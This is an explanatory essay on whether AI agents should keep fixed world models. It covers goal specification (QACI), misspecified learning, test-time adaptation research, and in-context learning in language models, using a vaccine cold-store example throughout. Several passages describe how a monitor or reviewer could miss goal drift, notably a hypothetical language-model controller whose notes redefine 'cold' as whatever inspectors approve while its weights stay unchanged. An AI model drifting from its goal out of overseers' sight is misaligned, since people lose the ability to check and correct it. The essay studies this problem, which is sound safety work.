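Its leading candidate is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Roughly, the formula identifies a stretch of time in which a person received a question and wrote an answer, then specifies what the person would have answered if the question had been different. The AI would use these hypothetical answers to decide what to do. The AI could change its ontology completely without changing the formula.

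The formula still has to pick out a particular person's question and answer from mathematical descriptions of possible worlds, so the pointers problem remains. A specific piece of data may be easier to identify than happiness or harm, because it has an exact sequence of bits. But the calculation also has to find the right copy in the right world and correctly predict what the person would have written. If it fails at either, the AI could pursue the wrong goal even though the formula hasn't changed.

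Testing would also be difficult. A weak AI might approximate the formula badly, and developers would learn little from its mistakes about how a stronger one would behave. Orthogonal accepts that developers would have to make sure the system was capable enough before they launched it. They would therefore need confidence in the design before they could observe it working. Orthogonal doesn't expect current AI methods to produce a suitable system, and it estimates that the plan might not succeed in even 10 per cent of possible futures.

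Other researchers prefer goals written in a learned ontology. In one online exchange, a researcher thought writing goals this way was much better than training an AI's behaviour, but said it would require extraordinarily good tools for reading the model and a definition that still works under strong optimisation. Another thought a simpler goal would reduce the need for precise tools, and that natural latents might keep the goal's meaning stable.

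Orthogonal's objection applies most strongly to an AI meant to keep redesigning itself. It applies less to a cold-store controller that uses one approved model for a year, because the ontology can't change during that time. The controller's designers can also calculate which action best serves their goal in any state of the model. Nobody can do that for QACI, because calculating its exact value is far beyond any real computer.

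## What an agent loses when it may not revise its world model

A controller that uses one approved model for a year can't change what its goal means, but it also learns very little. It can lose out in four ways.

A fixed model's probabilities become wrong when the compressor wears out or the coils ice up. The model may also lack a variable that matters, such as the light that ruins the new vaccine. Even if people know about that variable, the agent can't represent it. Nor can the agent form concepts that nobody has thought of yet, so it can't do much science. Designers who want a readable model also usually build it separately from the planner, so they lose any benefit of training the two together.

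### Spoiled vaccine that counts as cold

Suppose the vaccine in the cold store can be warm, cold and usable, or frozen and spoiled. The model still has only "warm" and "cold", and its encoder records frozen vaccine as cold.

| Cooling | Really warm | Really usable | Really frozen | "Cold" in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

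The planner compares 0.99 with 0.95 and chooses strong cooling. The loss in usable stock is

$$0.94 - 0.59 = 0.35$$

for each decision, or 35 batches in every 100.

A learning controller could recover from the iced coils described earlier because the stock came out warm more often than the model predicted. Here the model's predictions match the records. It gives strong cooling a 0.99 chance of producing "cold", and the encoder reports "cold" 99 times in 100. More data would only confirm that estimate, and a monitor that compared predicted with recorded states would detect no error.

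Changing the goal doesn't help either. The goal can score only two states, warm stock and cold stock, so the planner will choose moderate cooling only if it prefers warm stock. A planner with that preference would switch the cooling off if it could.

The observations may even contain evidence of the missing state. The thermometer might read −5 °C on some nights and 4 °C on others, but the encoder discards the difference. Repairing the model requires a third state, an encoder that recognises it, new probabilities, and a score of 0 for frozen stock. An engineer could add these in an afternoon after opening a few boxes, but the controller isn't allowed to change its model.

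People already understand freezing damage, but suppose some properly stored batches fail because of a contaminant that nobody has identified. A researcher would guess that an unknown factor was involved and design experiments to find it. An agent with a fixed ontology could still do useful calculations, such as comparing millions of cooling schedules, but it couldn't represent the unknown factor. If designers let it build new terms out of the old ones, it could do some of the researcher's work, but it could also give the old terms new meanings, as it did when it used two imaginary boxes as a code for four conditions.

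### Where a learner settles when the truth is outside its model

Economists have studied learners with misspecified models because people also make decisions with wrong models. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the favourable case, in which the truth is among the models a Bayesian learner considers. In the long run, the learner's beliefs concentrate on the true transition probabilities, and its actions are optimal given those beliefs.

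If the truth is not among them, the learner's beliefs settle on the closest wrong model. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which de Blanc also used to compare ontologies. If $Q$ gives the true transition probabilities and $Q_\theta$ those of a candidate model, the learner ends up with

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

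where $m(s,a)$ is the share of the time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Esponda and Pouzo call the outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent's actions are also the best ones according to the model it has come to believe.

The weights $m$ make the closest model depend on the agent's own behaviour. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) develops this point for agents whose actions affect later states. Suppose inspectors tell the cold-store controller every morning whether the stock is usable, and the controller considers only two models, both of them wrong.

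| Chance of usable stock | Strong cooling | Moderate cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A controller that starts with strong cooling finds usable stock on about 59 mornings in 100. Model A predicted 60 and model B predicted 80, so the evidence typically favours A by about 90,000 to one. Strong cooling is the best choice under model A, so the controller keeps using it and never discovers how wrong A is about moderate cooling. A controller that starts with moderate cooling comes to believe B instead and does much better. Both controllers have reached an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a similar case, in which a researcher decides how much effort to put into work that may be accepted or rejected. The researcher's beliefs settle on the closer of two wrong models, and the resulting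 strategy is consistent with that model.

The controller could escape by trying both settings, since model B fits better if the controller uses each half the time. Permission to change models wouldn't be enough, because a controller that believed A would have no reason to adopt B. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) examines when a wrong model survives competition from a rival, and compares someone who may switch models with a "dogmatic modeler" who never does. Once the first person has stopped switching, the two act identically if they have the same beliefs and policy.

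Data on every action would still not guarantee good decisions. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) point out in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* that the model with the smallest prediction error may not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data and computation. This is because prediction error includes errors about things that don't matter to the goal.

In the cold store, the learner might have to choose between two models. The first predicts humidity perfectly but leads to the wrong cooling. The second leads to the right cooling but is slightly wrong about humidity. If the store records humidity every minute and each reading adds 0.01 to the second model's divergence, its humidity error adds 14.4 a day. The first model's cooling error might add only 0.5 a day, because there is one inspection each morning. The learner would therefore settle on the first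 model, and the vaccine would spoil.

### An agent that is smaller than its world

According to the "big world hypothesis", which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, for most problems designers cannot avoid these losses by building a model that leaves nothing out. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises it, the agent can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the value or best action for every state. More computing power may not make a complete model possible, because people will also use it to deploy more complex agents, which the model would then have to include.

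*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this idea. The agent is part of the environment it is trying to predict, and that environment can simulate an agent of any limited size. This constrains the agent however large it becomes.

A limited agent may do best by learning continually and forgetting what it no longer needs. Suppose a controller has memory for the details of three vaccines, and the store handles twelve in a year, three at a time. A learning controller can always hold the details of the current three, but a fixed one has to choose three in advance and on average will know only a quarter of the stock.

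*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a good test environment for continual learning, the best agent of limited size should never stop learning. This is a requirement for simulators and doesn't show that real tasks have the same property. The big world hypothesis implies that every model omits something, but the omission may not affect the goal. A refrigeration engineer can keep vaccines cold while ignoring nearly everything else in the world. Omissions are more likely to matter for an agent that manages a hospital, where almost any fact could turn out to be relevant.

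### What updating recovers when the environment changes

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, compares robot planners that keep a fixed world model with planners that update theirs as they work. After each short movement, the updating planner compares the predicted latent state with the observed one, makes one small adjustment to a few layers of the network, and plans again. It starts every new task from the original weights.

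In one test, an agent had to cross mazes with layouts it had not seen in training. Using a planner based on gradient descent, it reached 53.3 per cent of the goals with the fixed model and 78.7 per cent with the updated one. Updating helped much less when the maze was familiar but its physics had changed. When Wang and colleagues reduced the agent's mass, updating raised the success rate from 77.3 to 82.0 per cent, and when they increased the damping, updating raised it from 77.3 to 78.7 per cent. Each figure comes from three runs of 50 trials, so the last difference could easily be due to chance.

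Wang and colleagues also converted the updated model's predictions back into images. A model trained on grey blocks often showed an unfamiliar red block as grey, and one trained on four shapes could show a new shape as a similar one from training. The updates still improved planning because the model predicted the block's movement more accurately, even when it got the colour or shape wrong. But the cold store's encoder makes the same kind of mistake when it records frozen vaccine as cold, and the difference between frozen and cold matters there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that light updating may not be enough when the new environment requires features absent from training.

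In *Adapt for Planning, not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) ran a broader comparison of three groups of agents. One kept a fixed model, another used the method from *AdaJEPA*, and the third used a new method, OpTTA, which adjusts the model for planning as well as prediction. The table shows the percentage of tasks each group solved when only the transition model could change and the encoder stayed fixed. "Image changes" are distortions such as blur, noise and darkening.

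| Task and change | World model | Fixed | Updated for prediction | Updated for prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, image changes | LeWorldModel | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Push-T, image changes | DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Push-T, image changes | Temporal straightening | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Reaching, image changes | LeWorldModel | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Two rooms, image changes | LeWorldModel | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
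| Push-T, new colours | Temporal straightening | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Pushing new shapes | Temporal straightening | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze, new physics | Temporal straightening | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

On average, the fixed model solved 53.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 59.9 per cent after updating for prediction and 66.5 per cent after updating for planning too. But updating made the agent slightly worse at moving between two rooms, and Mete and colleagues don't know why. A fixed model can also do worse than an updated one when nothing has changed. On ordinary Push-T with LeWorldModel, OpTTA raised success from 80.0 to 92.0 per cent because the original model was imperfect.

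Designers who want stable variables may be able to get much of the benefit of learning without changing the encoder, which turns observations into latent states, but the evidence is mixed. In the seven settings where Mete and colleagues also let the encoder change, OpTTA's average gain was 13.5 points, the same as with a fixed encoder. Wang and colleagues, however, found that updating the transition model alone worked less well for distorted images and new mazes, because part of the error enters through the encoder.

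In all these experiments, the goal is an image, which the system can re-encode after each update. A goal written as a formula over latent variables would have LeCun's problem if the encoder changed.

### A fixed model with a few adjustable numbers

Designers may be able to correct outdated facts without retraining anything. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, consider a robot whose movements no longer match its commands because a joint has slipped or an axis has lost its calibration. Their system, ACTUS, keeps the world model fixed and uses it to predict what would have happened under different possible faults.

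Let $T(\delta)$ be a distortion of the command, such as a rotation of 10 degrees. The system looks for the distortion that best explains the recent observations:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta \sum_t \big\lVert z_{t+1} - f\big(z_t, T(\delta)\,a_t\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed transition model. The full method also weights the errors by the size of the model's normal errors. Once the evidence for a fault is strong enough, the system sends commands that cancel the fault. If the arm turns every movement 10 degrees to the left, the system aims 10 degrees to the right.

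With faulty commands, ACTUS raised success on Push-T from 65.0 to 86.2 per cent, and on a harder cube task from 37.8 to 43.2 per cent. It did better than five methods that adapt the model, and about as well as a planner that was given the true distortion at the same moment. On a real robot arm, an offset in the base joint that the joint sensors had not detected caused a reaching error of about 36 mm. ACTUS reduced this error to between 3 and 5 mm.

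Li and colleagues also explain why a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the total prediction error increases, a common approach, could miss such a fault. A weakened motor moves the arm less, and small movements are easier to predict, so the fault can reduce the total error. Their test looks only for errors in the directions that one of the listed faults would produce.

This is the best evidence that an agent can keep a fixed model without losing much. The system learns only a few numbers, four for movements in a plane and six for movements in space, and people know what each number means. The goal doesn't change, because the system corrects its commands, not its description of the world. But people must list the possible kinds of fault in advance. A controller with an adjustable number for "loss of cooling power" could cope with iced coils, but it would still record frozen vaccine as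 cold.

WorldCloner, a game-playing agent described in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), learns readable rules that predict what each action will do. When an observation contradicts a rule, the agent infers that the environment has changed, updates the rule, and uses the revised rules to retrain its policy in simulation. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a single observation after the change is enough to update the model, and the agent needs fewer interactions with the new environment than agents with neural world models or no world model.

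A reviewer could read the changed rule, which is much easier than comparing two neural networks. But WorldCloner learns only when a prediction fails, so it would learn nothing about "cold" in the cold store, where every prediction about it succeeds.

### Training the model for the planner

A readable model is usually built only to describe the world accurately, and the planner has to use it as it is. Researchers call the conflict between accurate prediction and good planning "objective mismatch", and Mete and colleagues give one reason it can persist while an agent learns. The agent observes only the results of actions it chose, so its model can fit those results well and still be wrong about the actions that would have reached the goal.

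OpTTA therefore adjusts the model to reduce the sum

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{planning}}$$

where the first term measures errors about what has just happened, and the second measures how far the planner's imagined outcomes are from the goal. A positive $\alpha$ makes the model optimistic. The agent then either succeeds or collects evidence that its optimism was mistaken. When Mete and colleagues made the model pessimistic instead, success in one Push-T test fell to 32.7 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for ordinary updating.

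Joseph and colleagues propose something similar for models that are too simple to represent the truth. Their method starts with the best-predicting model and changes its parameters whenever this raises the estimated reward of the resulting policy. It often did much better than the best-predicting model in simulations of driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole, and in an experiment on keeping a real plate upright in flowing water.

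Both methods improve performance by making the model a less neutral description of the world. If an OpTTA-style model predicts that strong cooling will keep the vaccine usable, the prediction may come from evidence about cooling or from training that favoured outcomes close to the goal. A safety filter that used the same model would have the same optimistic bias. In their experiments, Mete and colleagues limit this effect by restoring the original model after each task.

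A reward function trained separately from the world model can also misjudge the states that the model predicts. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) observes that a flawed transition model may predict states that never occur in the real environment, and nobody has specified rewards for those states. A reward function trained only on real states could give them any score, including a very high one. Training it on the model's predictions would help, but people would have to repeat the training whenever the model changed.

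This loss is hard to quantify. The two updating methods in the table differ by 6.6 points on average, but that figure comes from briefly adjusting an existing model. Training the whole system together from the start might gain more, but it might also leave nothing that people could read.

### Fixed weights that still learn

Language models seem to be a counterexample to much of this. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before people use it, but the model still learns new rules from the text it is given. This ability is called in-context learning.

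A striking example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the grid games described earlier, in a standard set-up that let it carry forward its own written notes. It scored up to 99.9 per cent in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

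With its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. It had to work out the rules while playing, and it invented a compact notation to do so. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Astra was adding missing variables to a world model without changing its weights.

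Training on similar games might explain some of this, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model may still have learned a lot from the first game. ARC Prize warns that its games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Astra's results are still strong evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules.

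They also weaken the case for fixing the weights as a safety measure. If the state of the model depends on its context $h_t$, which includes earlier observations, notes and stored reasoning, then

$$z_t = E_\theta(o_t, h_t)$$

and the same observation can produce a different latent state, and a different score on the goal, even though the weights $\theta$ never change. Suppose a language model runs the cold store with instructions to keep the stock cold. Over several months, its notes begin to use "cold" as shorthand for any batch that the inspector will approve. A reviewer could confirm that the weights were identical to the approved version, but the agent would be pursuing another goal.

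*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) examined how a model's internal representations change in response to context. The experimenters arranged ordinary words on a grid or other graph and showed the model long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the graph. With enough examples, the representations suddenly reorganised to match the graph instead of the words' usual meanings. When the words already had a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new structure appeared but didn't displace the old one.

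A new representation might not affect what the model does. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on similar grids. After learning where the words were, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and had to apply it to another word. Their internal states reflected the layout, but their best results were only about 40 per cent, on a grid of 16 words. When the experimenters listed the coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, which suggests that the models struggled mainly to use the layout they had learned, not to understand the rule.

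Lepori and colleagues found that the leading reasoning models of the time could only sometimes use such structures. Those models predate Astra, so the finding is weak evidence about current systems, but it does suggest a difficulty for monitoring. The models may have tracked the grid in their written reasoning rather than in the arrangement of their internal states, so a tool that examined only the internal states could miss a change in the concepts a model was using.

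If an agent's in-context learning is weak, fixing its weights keeps its ontology fairly stable, but it suffers most of the losses described above. An agent with strong in-context learning avoids many of those losses, but fixed weights no longer guarantee what its concepts mean. The safety benefit and the losses shrink together because both come from preventing the agent from representing the world in new terms.

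Some designs partly avoid this problem. A system like ACTUS can learn the value of a number whose meaning people have already fixed, so it gains accuracy at little risk to the goal. Designers could also erase the context after each task, which stops new meanings from building up but makes the agent learn everything again, or let the agent keep only notes that people can read. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with visible notes and 98.6 per cent with its hidden reasoning preserved. Readability may account for only part of that gap, because the second set-up also managed long conversations differently.

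### Which tasks could bear the cost

An agent loses least from a fixed ontology when people know which variables matter, the environment changes slowly, and someone checks the results without relying on the model. The vaccine store can meet these conditions, and so can many industrial processes and the narrow domains that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for formal proofs.

The independent check matters a great deal. Suppose the store handles one batch a week, and a change of supplier makes strong cooling freeze 40 per cent of the batches. If reviewers inspect the vaccine and revise the model once a year, the mistake will last for 26 weeks on average and cost about

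$$26 \times 0.35 \approx 9$$

usable batches. With monthly reviews, the average loss would be less than one. But reviewers who read only the controller's records would see "cold" every time and might never correct the mistake.

An agent with a fixed world model is unsuited to scientific research, because the purpose of research is to find concepts that aren't yet in anyone's model. It is also unsuited to tasks that involve opponents. People who commit fraud change their methods, and they would have months to study a detector that couldn't learn new ones. A household robot would lose less. It could manage with fixed concepts for dishes and furniture, but it would regularly meet objects its designers hadn't included.

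Developers may be unwilling to fix the world model even where the task allows it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* considers the objection that its design would be uncompetitive. If developers train the world model, search procedure and utility function together, the parts can fit one another more closely and use computing power more efficiently, so systems built this way might be the first to reach general intelligence. The three researchers find this plausible but reply that modular systems should need less data, because their structure already contains useful assumptions. One of them later came to expect that the core of intelligence would be a powerful search procedure learned inside a system trained as a whole.

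Some evidence supports the reply. V-JEPA 2-AC needed few robot recordings because its encoder had already been trained, although that training took far more video. Joseph and colleagues likewise favour small, slightly wrong models because such models need less data than a large table that could represent the truth.

However, this argument supports building an agent from separate parts, and those parts can still learn. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a world model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded in 28.1 per cent of trials when fixed and 60.8 per cent when updated during use. A fixed model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded in only 43.5 per cent. A developer with little data would therefore have good reason to choose a modular design and let it keep learning.
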